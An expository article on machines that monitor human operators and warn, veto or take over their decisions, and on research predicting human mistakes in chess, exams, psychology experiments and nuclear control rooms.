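# AI systems that monitor human operators and block or replace their decisions

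## How a machine can watch, block or replace a human operator

Some machines watch the people who operate them and step in when a person seems unfit to continue or about to make a mistake. One example is the pre-crash safety system in a car. Suppose a driver is looking at a phone when the car ahead brakes hard. The system tightens the seat belt and sounds a warning. If the driver is still late to brake, the system applies the brakes. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes this sequence for cars in Japan.

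The operator is the person whose work the machine watches. Here the operator is the driver, but an operator can also be a pilot, a clinician, a trader, an umpire or a worker in a control room. In a veto, the machine stops an action that the operator has chosen. The operator can cancel a soft veto immediately, for instance by confirming the action or giving a reason, but cannot cancel a hard veto. In a takeover, the machine acts in the operator's place, as the car does when it brakes. In an override, the human cancels a veto or a takeover.

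### Judging the person and judging the decision

A machine can judge whether an operator is stressed, drowsy, drunk or unconscious, and can estimate workload, which is how much of the person's mental capacity the current task takes up. Szabó and Jóvér, in *Biofeedback Assistant to Improve Control Room Operators Reliability*, propose an assistant that would record heart rate and skin conductance, follow eye movements and posture with 3D cameras, and respond to a sleepy operator by changing the lighting, vibrating the chair or suggesting exercise. They report no results. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers newer work that uses AI to look for signs of overload, fatigue and stress in data from wearables and other sensors.

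An operator's state is only an indirect guide to mistakes, because a tired operator may still choose correctly and a misleading display may cause an alert one to choose wrongly. Xiao and colleagues recount that unclear control-panel signals combined with operator error to produce a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A heart-rate sensor would not have detected the problem with the panel.

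A machine can instead judge the decision itself, but it then needs a standard for what is right. In a cockpit, the standard can be a safe height above the ground. In chess, it can be the move a much stronger program would play. When nobody can tell at the time which choice is right, the machine can flag a choice as unusual but has no basis for calling it wrong.

A wrong decision can also be either an error of omission, which is a failure to do something necessary, or an error of commission, which is a wrong or unnecessary action. The machine can't block an omission, because there is no action to block. If a driver has not braked, for example, the car can only warn the driver or take over.

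### Steps of intervention

The table below orders the machine's possible responses by how forceful they are. The aviation examples come from Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), and the two steering examples come from Inagaki and Sheridan's *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012).

| Step | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows information and leaves the operator to interpret it | A cockpit display colours terrain red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft |
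| Warn | Announces a danger or tells the operator how to respond | A collision-avoidance system calls "climb, climb, climb", and the pilot should begin within five seconds |
| Ask for confirmation | Pauses and asks whether the operator means it | A computer asks before it deletes a file |
| Soft veto | Blocks the action unless the operator insists | The steering wheel stiffens against a lane change into the path of a faster car, and the driver can push through |
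| Hard veto | Blocks the action even if the operator insists | The car ignores the driver's steering for a while |
| Takeover | Acts in the operator's place | A combat aircraft pulls up by itself when the pilot does not respond to a ground-collision warning |

A soft veto differs only slightly from a request for confirmation. A computer can request confirmation of every deletion without assessing whether any of them is a mistake. It issues a soft veto when it has assessed a particular action as a mistake, and overriding the veto usually takes more effort than confirming a request.

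Scales of this sort go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so Sheridan and Verplank asked how much of each decision a computer could take on, and set out ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then reports to the human always (7), only if asked (8), or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts and ignores the human altogether.

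In this ten-level scheme, the human vetoes the computer. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the scheme assumes a human supervisor who starts the activity and then monitors it. None of the levels describes a computer that stops something the human is already doing, so the table above needs different steps.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. A computer that only fetches options sits low on the scale, yet it has a lot of power if it filters them and the human has no other way to learn what they are. The same doubt applies to the steps in the table. Inagaki (2003) notes that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may delay the fire bell until it reaches a height such as 400 feet. The pilot cannot react to the bell until it rings, so a system that only informs can shape a decision more than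 one that warns. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that the levels in the original paper were never intended as guidance for designers.

### When stopping an action is worth it

A machine that is unsure can still have good reason to intervene. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *L* the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and *C* the harm of stopping a right one. If the machine lets the action through, the expected harm is *pL*. If it stops the action, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*, because stopping does damage only when the action was right. Stopping is therefore better when

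*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), so the machine should stop any action with more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the two harms are equal, it should stop only actions that are more likely wrong than right.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a physician who does not know whether a patient has a disease. There are two because the physician can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. A machine's nearest equivalent to a test is asking the operator to confirm, since the operator may have information that the machine lacks.

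The threshold for intervening also depends on the kind of intervention. A needless warning does less harm than needless emergency braking, but a warning helps only if the operator heeds it. Suppose a crash does 1,000 units of harm, a false warning 1, and false braking 50, and drivers respond in time to half of all warnings. Warning then does less expected harm than doing nothing once the probability of a crash passes about 0.2 percent, while braking does less than warning only above about 9 percent. This difference is a reason to build systems that warn first and act later, provided there is time for both.

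### False alarms, misses and rare events

A false alarm occurs when the machine judges a fit operator unfit or a right decision wrong. A miss occurs when it fails to notice an unfit operator or a wrong decision. The two errors trade off because the evidence overlaps. For example, a driver checking a mirror and a driver dozing off both take their eyes off the road. If designers make the system more sensitive, it catches more dozing drivers but also disturbs more attentive ones. Only better evidence reduces both errors. The same difficulty arises when people watch machines, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) analyses human oversight of AI systems as a signal detection task.

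A system can get better evidence by waiting, but this leaves the operator less time to respond. Jones describes this dilemma for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An early warning gives the driver more time to respond, but is more likely to be unnecessary, because a sensor has erred or the hazard goes away by itself.

A machine's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on the base rate, which is how common unfit operators or wrong decisions are among all the cases it checks. Suppose a machine catches every wrong action and flags 1 percent of the right ones. If 100 actions in 1,000 are wrong, it raises 109 alarms and 100 of them are correct, a precision of 92 percent. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, it raises about 11 alarms and one is correct, so its precision falls to 9 percent even though its error rates haven't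 changed. Drunk or unconscious drivers are rare, so a car that checks for them faces the second situation.

Stopping the operator can be justified even when precision is low. With *L* at 99 times *C*, the threshold rule allows almost 99 false alarms for each correct one. But frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the machine's advice, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes as the "cry-wolf effect". The paper cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a human with an alarm may outperform a human alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Besides briefly annoying the operator, each false alarm weakens the response to the next alarm. Hard vetoes and takeovers do not depend on the operator's response, but a false one does more damage than a false alarm.

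### Why a machine might act unasked

Law and engineering doctrine have both favoured leaving the final decision to the human. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and the principle of "human-centered automation" gives the human final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that safety may nevertheless require a machine to take authority without being told to. People do not always heed warnings, and even those who do need time to understand them.

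The first case is a driver who has not noticed that the car ahead is braking. A warning prevents the crash only if the system detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking does not need the driver's response. If the system detects 95 percent of dangers and 99 percent of failures to brake, its two kinds of error are independent, and drivers respond in time to 80 percent of warnings, then warnings prevent about 75 percent of the crashes (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80) and automatic braking about 94 percent (0.95 × 0.99). Other figures change the size of the gap, but automatic braking prevents more crashes unless drivers respond in time to every warning.

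However, the calculation leaves out the harm that errors cause. Both systems mistake a safe road for a dangerous one equally often, and Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that braking on a safe road can get the car hit from behind. Their model shows that automatic braking prevents more of the crashes in question, but whether it does less harm overall depends on *C*, *L* and how often the system is wrong.

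Time pressure strengthens their argument. When an engine fails during the take-off run, pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the failure, decide whether to stop, and begin stopping. Inagaki (2003) analysed this choice mathematically and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make it. The pilot should decide while the aircraft is far below its decision speed, above which the rule is to continue the take-off. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at that speed and the pilot may hesitate. In an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were more accurate when authority shifted between pilot and computer than when only the displays were improved.

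An overloaded operator may also be unable to ask for help. The engineer William Rouse observed in 1988 that anyone with enough attention to spare to instruct an aid could probably do the task without it. Inagaki (2003) reviews laboratory studies with mixed results. In one, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to. In another, participants did better on one of their tasks when they chose for themselves when to switch on the automation.

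Inagaki and Sheridan's second case is a veto. A driver begins to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. By the same multiplication as before, a hard veto prevents the most crashes, but the system's task is harder than in the first case, where it only had to check the brakes. It must infer early on that the driver means to change lanes, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a hard veto on lane changes, even though the simulated system made no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people resist a machine that forbids what they want to do, though they accept one that acts when they have failed to. They suggest a soft veto instead. It lets through some crashes that a hard veto would prevent, so the choice between them depends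 on when an operator should be able to override the system.

Japanese regulators also worried that drivers who expected the car to brake for them would stop watching the road, so the pre-crash systems of 2011 were designed to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki (2011) thinks this danger is small for emergency braking, because drivers rarely see it work and gain nothing by leaving the last few seconds to the car. The argument is plausible, but Inagaki does not support it with observations of drivers.

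### Fixed rules and learned models

Many of the systems that veto or replace operators in practice are rule-based. An engineer writes the condition for stepping in, and the system does not learn from data. Inagaki (2003) gives the general form, in which the automation takes over the task if a certain critical event occurs. Such a system does not need to calculate *p*, because its designers balance the two harms, well or badly, when they choose the condition.

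Experience with fixed rules is still relevant to systems that learn. With either kind, operators have the same few seconds to respond to an alarm, can lose patience with false alarms, and may need a way to override the system when it is wrong. But the record of rule-based systems is a much poorer guide to how often, and in which cases, a learned model will err. An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out when it will trigger. Even so, operators can confuse two conditions that differ only slightly, and the machine's behaviour then surprises them. Inagaki (2003) expects this to be more likely when the rules are complicated. With a learned model, the operator may have no written condition to study.

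## Predicting mistakes in chess, where machines and people have been compared

Chess is a good setting for comparing how well machines and people predict human mistakes. Websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games, every regular player has a numerical skill rating, and for some positions computers have worked out the right answer exactly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, trained a model to predict whether a player's next move would be a mistake, then gave chess players a version of the same task. The model did better, but it had information that the people lacked. That model and the later ones in this section learn from data, and none warns a player or blocks a move.

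### What counts as a mistake

An ordinary chess program, or engine, gives moves scores that may be wrong. It may also score one move higher than another when both lead to a draw, and it would be odd to call the lower-scored move a mistake. Anderson and colleagues avoided these problems by using a tablebase, a table that shows whether the player to move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly. Theirs covered positions with up to six pieces. Programmers build a tablebase backwards by starting from finished positions such as checkmates, finding the positions that lead to them in one move, and continuing until they have covered every position up to a chosen number of pieces.

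In this study, a blunder is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A player who is already losing cannot blunder under this definition, so the researchers excluded losing positions. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by the world's strongest tournament players.

They measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has ten legal moves and four of them throw away a win, the blunder potential is 0.4. Someone moving at random would blunder 40 percent of the time. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits how much better. Let *n* be the number of legal moves and *b* the number of blunders, and suppose a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

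*b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*).

The best fit for *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When four of ten possible moves are blunders, the formula gives an amateur a 4 percent chance of blundering and a tournament player 0.7 percent. When eight are blunders, the chances rise to 21 percent for the amateur and 4 percent for the tournament player, who is then about as likely to blunder as an amateur facing four.

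### Difficulty, skill and time

The recorded games show the same pattern. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point increase in rating lowered it. A 600-point gap is large, since under the rating formula the stronger player should score about 97 percent of the points.

The amateurs had three minutes each for the whole game, and their blunder rate hardly changed until they had about ten seconds left. In a longer version of the study, Anderson and colleagues (2017) report that players with ten seconds left blundered on 5 to 7.5 percent of moves, depending on their skill. Under the most extreme time pressure, the rate was close to 11 percent regardless of skill. Players also blundered more often on slower moves, with a rate of about 4 percent for moves made almost instantly and more than 8 percent for those that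 took over three seconds. This is probably because people slow down when they are unsure, and the extra time does not fully make up for the harder decision.

To test how well blunders could be predicted, Anderson and colleagues took 6.6 million decisions by amateurs in the most common positions. Because blunders were rare, they discarded other moves until blunders made up half of the remaining 600,000 cases, so guessing would be right half the time. They then trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of learned yes-or-no questions, on different sets of information.

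| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of the player and the opponent | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All difficulty features | 75% |
| Difficulty features, ratings and time | 75% |

The difficulty features were counts of safe moves and blunders among the player's possible moves and the opponent's possible replies. Adding ratings and time to a model that already used these features did not improve its predictions.

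Positions in the data varied from nearly harmless to ones with a single safe move, so difficulty had a lot of room to affect the result. The researchers also made predictions separately within each of 25 positions that had more than 500 recorded blunders. Rating alone was then 62 percent accurate, and time 54 percent. For a monitor of people who all do much the same task, an operator's skill might therefore be more useful for predicting mistakes than it appears from the table.

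In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, even though they had a forced win. A monitor that assumed stronger players blunder less would be wrong in those positions.

### The quiz for human predictors

To compare the model with people, Anderson and colleagues made an online quiz and advertised it on two chess forums. Each question showed two positions with White to move, along with the players' ratings and remaining time. White had blundered in exactly one of the two, and the participant had to say which. Across about 6,000 answers from 720 people, participants were right 69 percent of the time and the model 79 percent.

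The model scored higher on pairs than its 75 percent on single positions because pairs are easier. If it rates both positions in a pair as dangerous, it will be wrong about one of them when it judges them separately, but it can still pick the more dangerous one. The fair comparison is therefore between 69 and 79 percent, a gap of ten points.

The ten-point gap between the model and the participants is hard to interpret because it reflects both knowledge of chess and knowledge of how people err. The model got nearly all its accuracy from blunder potential, which the researchers calculated from the tablebase, while the participants had to work out which moves were blunders before judging whether someone would play one. A cleaner test would tell the participants how many of the moves were blunders, or give the model only the board position. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict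 the participants' guesses, blunder potential was again the most useful feature, so the participants may have been estimating the same quantity less exactly.

The participants were also volunteers who answered about eight questions each, while the model had learned from a very large set of labelled decisions. The 69 percent is an average over individual answers, so it doesn't measure how well a strong coach, a group voting together, or someone who knew the player could do. A supervisor at work often knows the operator and can watch for signs that a diagram and two ratings leave out.

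Both scores would also look very different at the real base rate. If the researchers kept every blunder when they balanced the data, about 300,000 of the 6.6 million decisions were blunders, or 4.5 percent. If the model correctly classifies 75 percent of blunders and 75 percent of sound moves, then in 1,000 ordinary moves it would flag 34 of the 45 blunders, but also 239 of the 955 sound moves. Only about one flagged move in eight would be a blunder. By the threshold rule in the previous section, stopping every flagged move would be worthwhile only if a blunder did at least seven times as much harm as stopping a sound move.

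### Prediction without a tablebase

Later work shows that a machine can predict blunders without a list of the bad moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on games from the website Lichess. They covered whole games, not just endings with few pieces, so they needed another definition of a blunder. They counted any move that lowered the player's chance of winning, as estimated by the engine Stockfish, by ten percentage points or more.

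On balanced data, the network was 67.7 percent accurate when given only the board, and 71.7 percent accurate when also given the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's score for the position. Because the engine's score was included, the four-point gain does not show how much the ratings and the clock contributed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 75 percent from 2016, because both the positions and the definition of a blunder had changed.

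The researchers also used a larger network to predict whether more than 10 percent of the people who reached a common position blundered in it, and it was correct 76.9 percent of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that grouping decisions reduces noise. If so, it is easier to recognise a situation in which people often make mistakes than to predict which person will make the next one.

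### Predicting the next move

The 2020 paper is better known for Maia, nine models that predict which move a person will play. Each model learned from 12 million games by players in one rating band. The best model matched just over half of human moves. Versions of Stockfish matched at most 41 percent, because an engine searches for the best move and people often play something else.

Progress since then has been slow. Maia-3, released in May 2026 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026), matches 57.1 percent of players' moves, up from 55.9 percent for the previous best model. The test left out the first ten moves of each game and every move after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy levels off at around 50 percent for weak and average players because their play is inconsistent. The same player may choose a different move when the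 same position comes up again, and a better model cannot remove that uncertainty.

Some apparent inconsistency has a cause outside the current position. In the 2017 version of the earlier study, the blunder rate in a position often depended on the opponent's previous move. In more than one in ten common positions, the rate differed by at least five percentage points between the two most common ways of reaching the position. Under the rules of chess, how a position was reached should make almost no difference, but the previous move may draw a player's attention to one part of the board.

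Otter, a smaller model from August 2026, uses this kind of history. It takes the last 20 moves and the state of the clock as input (Kumar S, 2026, *Otter*). In a test on slower games, it predicted the human's move 55.23 percent of the time, and the human's move was among its five likeliest 91 percent of the time. Maia-3 was tested on different games, so this score can't be used to rank the two models.

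*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compares its model, which also uses the clock, with Maia-3 on the same positions. In November 2026, the model scored 57.88 percent to Maia-3's 57.46 percent under Maia-3's test rules. When Dziwniel and Lu added faster games and moves made in time trouble, it led by 56.79 to 55.45 percent. Its lead was almost five points when players had less than 5 percent of their starting time left.

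### Why the usual move hides the mistake

A model can match more than half of all human moves and still predict very few blunders. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Maia-2* that their model and its predecessors generally became less accurate as the human's move got worse. They explain that bad moves are more random than good ones, which tend to be alike.

Suppose 1,000 players with the same rating face the same position. Of these, 550 play one sound move, 250 play another, and the other 200 blunder, split evenly among four bad moves. A model that predicts the most likely move will pick the first sound move and be right 55 percent of the time, which is a normal score for such models. It will never predict a blunder here, even though one player in five makes one.

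*Transcendence* (2024) describes this effect as a majority vote. A model that learns from many players and then always picks its most likely move drops their individual errors, so it can play better than any of them. This helps it win games, but it removes the mistakes that an error monitor needs to predict.

Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to training. Blunders are rare, so mispredicting them adds little to the total error that training tries to reduce. Kumar S considers this a limitation of every earlier model of human chess too.

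That verdict is too broad, because these models give every legal move a probability, and a researcher can draw moves at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the top one. In the example, a model with accurate probabilities would then blunder in about 200 of 1,000 draws. Dziwniel and Lu tried this on positions where players were nearly out of time. The humans had blundered on 11.6 percent of these moves, the model with the clock blundered on 11.4 percent, and a matching model without it blundered on 9.5 percent. When the researchers kept the boards the same but changed the first model's clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 percent. Part of the underprediction therefore came from leaving out the clock. This also fits the weak result for time in 2016, since the clock can be of little use in predicting most moves and still matter a great deal in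 the last few seconds.

A forecaster who gave every one of those moves an 11.6 percent chance of being a blunder would match the overall rate exactly but could not tell a dangerous position from a safe one. Turning a move predictor into a blunder predictor means adding up the probabilities of all the bad moves, which requires knowing which moves are bad. In the example the sum is 20 percent, even though no single blunder has more than a 5 percent chance. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried using their move-prediction models to predict blunders and found that networks trained specifically to predict blunders did far better.

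### Checking a move instead of predicting it

In chess, the situation can predict a mistake better than the player's skill or the time available, and this seems to be the lesson most likely to carry over to other work. Anderson and colleagues ask whether the same holds for physicians with difficult cases and drivers on dangerous roads, but their data cannot show whether it does and include no direct measure of stress or fatigue. The chess results are still a reason to record how hard each decision was before blaming the person who got it wrong.

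A machine that can veto moves does not need to predict blunders if it can calculate blunder potential, the study's best predictor. That calculation requires the result of every legal move, so the machine can wait for the player to choose a move and look up its result. In positions with six pieces or fewer, this check would catch every blunder and never flag a sound move, whereas the prediction model was wrong in about a quarter of the balanced cases. The check works equally well for beginners and champions and needs no information about the player.

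A system that predicts mistakes can act earlier than one that waits to detect them. A coaching program could tell a player to slow down before a dangerous move, and a supervisor who can't check every decision could start with those most likely to be wrong. Prediction may also be the only option when an action takes effect too quickly to be stopped, or when the danger is that the operator will do nothing.

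Outside the tablebase, even a very strong engine is an imperfect guide to what will work for people. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scores as practically equal. After adjusting for ratings, Park found that many of them consistently favoured one side in human games, typically by about two percentage points. Players who choose an opening may know it unusually well, so the position itself may not be the cause. Even so, a machine that checked moves by engine score alone could treat two choices as equal when people do better after one of them.

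Many jobs have no equivalent of a tablebase, and the right answer becomes clear only afterwards, if at all. The blunder network from 2020 is closer to that situation. It needed an engine to label its training games, but once trained it could predict blunders from the board alone.

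## Predicting mistakes in exams, experiments and control rooms

The chess model predicted blunders better than people did, but it had a list of the bad moves. Exams, psychology experiments and control rooms offer poorer data. An examiner knows the right answer to a question but not how many students will miss it. Many choices in experiments have no right answer, and serious mistakes by reactor crews are too rare to provide much data. None of the predictors in this section blocks an operator's action. All of them learn from data except human reliability analysis, in which experts follow written methods.

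### Exams

Exam boards usually measure the difficulty of a question by trying it out on students, which is slow and expensive. A language model that could estimate difficulty from the text alone would make these trials unnecessary. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on 4,183 questions with known student results. Of these, 667 came from the US medical licensing exam, 793 tested English reading comprehension, and the rest came from the SAT, a US college admission test (1,338 on reading and writing and 1,385 on mathematics).

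Each model received a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard it was. The researchers compared these estimates with the student results by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on the mathematics questions. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44. GPT-5 scored only 0.34, although it answered more of the questions correctly.

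In all five model families that Li and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger version had the higher average score for predicting difficulty, for example 0.35 against 0.24 for Qwen2.5. These scores do not support their conclusion that larger models predict difficulty no better. They support the narrower claim that newer models, and models better at answering the questions, do not reliably predict difficulty better.

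The models' estimates also agreed with each other more than with the student results, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Averaging the best models' estimates raised the correlation in mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66 but did not help on the medical questions.

One likely reason is that the models find too few questions difficult. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70 percent were answered correctly by at least nine in ten models. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models were also poor at predicting their own mistakes. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

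*NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) provides a small baseline of human difficulty estimates, which Li and colleagues did not collect. Three professors at the University of Groningen estimated what percentage of students would correctly answer each of 112 true/false questions, 59 from a course on neural networks and 53 from one on advanced machine learning. The professors knew the subject but had not taught either course. They saw the correct answers and one example question with its actual percentage. Google's Gemini 2.5 received the same instructions and example.

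The researchers also trained a support vector machine, a type of learning algorithm, on students' past results to predict those results from language models' uncertainty. Nine models of varying strength first tried to answer each question, and the researchers recorded how much probability each model gave its answer and whether the answer changed when the options swapped places. The table gives the rank correlations and the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

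| Predictor | Correlation, neural networks | Correlation, machine learning | Error, neural networks | Error, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 | 19.2 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5, all questions together | 0.18 | 0.08 | 19.9 | 24.3 |
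| Average result for every question | – | – | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Trained on model uncertainty | 0.81 | 0.58 | 14.8 | 10.7 |

Gemini ranked the questions better than any professor in both courses when it was given one question at a time, but it did worse than the best professor in each course when it was given all the questions together, as the professors were. Predicting the average result for every question produced a smaller error than Gemini or any of the professors, but this requires past results, and the professors had only one. Zotos and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the professors with the trained predictor is arguably unfair.

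The trained predictor's scores are much higher but fragile. It learned from 47 questions in one course and 42 in the other, which left 12 and 11 for testing. A correlation of 0.58 on 11 questions falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A random forest, another learning algorithm, reached only 0.27 and 0.28 with the same uncertainty data.

The two studies need not conflict. Gemini's best correlations are about as weak as those in the larger study, but the professors' estimates were even weaker. Li and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on student results, and they say that examples of real students' errors might help. The trained predictor is some evidence that they would. Neither study shows how teachers in general compare with machines. A medical examiner who has marked the same kind of question for years might do much better than the models'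 0.13.

### Psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts an individual person's next choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The experiments cover 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. In another, they watch a stream of letters and press a key when a letter matches the one shown two places earlier.

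The researchers made Centaur by tuning Llama to predict the choices of 90 percent of the participants, and kept the other 10 percent for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the tuning 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

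It also worked on some tasks that were missing from its training data. When people chose among three slot machines instead of two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. On logic questions from a law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and untuned Llama 1.92. Binz and colleagues also found that people took longer over choices Centaur was less certain about, and that its uncertainty tracked their response times better than the other models' did. A monitor might use this link to tell ordinary hesitation over a hard choice from unusual slowness, though nobody tested this.

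These comparisons were all with other models, so the scores cannot show whether Centaur predicts people as well as people do. In a further test, Binz and colleagues gave Centaur a task from an earlier study, in which participants had tried to predict the responses of either humans or an artificial agent in four economic games. Centaur was right about the humans 64 percent of the time and about the agent 35 percent of the time. The participants had also predicted the humans more accurately. The test was meant to check whether Centaur resembled human predictors, including in what they find difficult, and not whether it could outperform them.

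Predicting a choice is also different from predicting a mistake. Someone who takes a guaranteed 3 points over an 80 percent chance of 4 is being cautious, and it would be odd to call that an error. Centaur's overall score combines tasks about such preferences with tasks that have right answers, so it is a poor measure of how well the model would predict errors.

Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur could stand in for participants. They distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from everything the person has done so far and producing a whole series of choices unaided.

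Their example is a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that expects players to repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds but wrong when a player switches machines. If it plays the game itself, it will tend to stay with the first machine after the swap. As with the chess models that pick the most likely move, a good average score can hide failures on the most important decisions.

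Centaur predicted choices in this game better than untuned Llama. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The choices it had to predict came from a standard mathematical model of learning, so this part of the critique does not compare Centaur with real players.

The other two tests did use human data. In one, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show this effect when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree, so whether Centaur plays like people depends partly on which features of play are compared. The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was new to Centaur. Players must work out an unstated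 rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

This weakness matters more when a designer tests an alarm on simulated operators than when a monitor watches a real one, because the monitor always has the real operator's latest actions to work from. An alarm might need to catch people who keep following a plan after the situation has changed, and judging by the card test, Centaur would simulate too many such people.

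### Experts predicting reactor crews

Nuclear regulators need to know how likely a crew is to make a serious mistake in an accident, but accidents are too rare to provide the figures. Human reliability analysis uses structured expert judgement to estimate them. The analysts first define a failure, such as not isolating a leaking steam generator in time. They then study the procedures and rate the conditions that could help or hinder the crew, such as the time available and the clarity of the instruments. Finally, they use a written method to turn these ratings into a probability. One method, SPAR-H, multiplies a base probability by a factor for each condition. Another, ASEP, adds the probability that the crew misdiagnoses the problem to the probability that it carries out the response incorrectly. In their review of human error, Xiao and colleagues name scarce data and reliance on expert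 judgement as persistent limitations.

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, compared such estimates with the performance of real crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews took part, and 13 teams of analysts estimated the probability of 15 failures. The staff who reviewed the estimates saw the crews' results only after finishing their review, and the staff who assessed the crews did not see the estimates.

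Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each failure, the analysts' estimates differed by a factor of about 10 in accidents where the steam generators lost their water supply, and by up to about 100 in accidents where a steam generator tube burst. No method was consistently more pessimistic than the others, although the NRC points out that regulators often assume certain methods give cautious estimates by design.

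Disagreement on this scale could change whether a machine intervenes. If it should step in when the chance of error is above 1 percent, as in the earlier threshold example, it would intervene based on one analyst's estimate of 3 percent but not on another's estimate of 0.3 percent.

Many analysts underestimated the chance of failure in the hardest scenarios. Every crew failed in one burst-tube scenario, but the team using ASEP had estimated a 2.5 percent chance of failure. The crews had to keep interpreting the situation and making decisions as they worked through the procedure, whereas the ASEP team had assumed that a crew following the right procedure had already diagnosed the problem.

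A similar problem arose when the steam generators were running dry and faulty instruments hid the falling water levels. Seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the generators were empty. The crews had trend displays that could have alerted them, but they were absorbed in the steps for restoring the water supply. Most of the analysts did expect trouble here and put the chance of failure above 10 percent, though many estimates were still too low.

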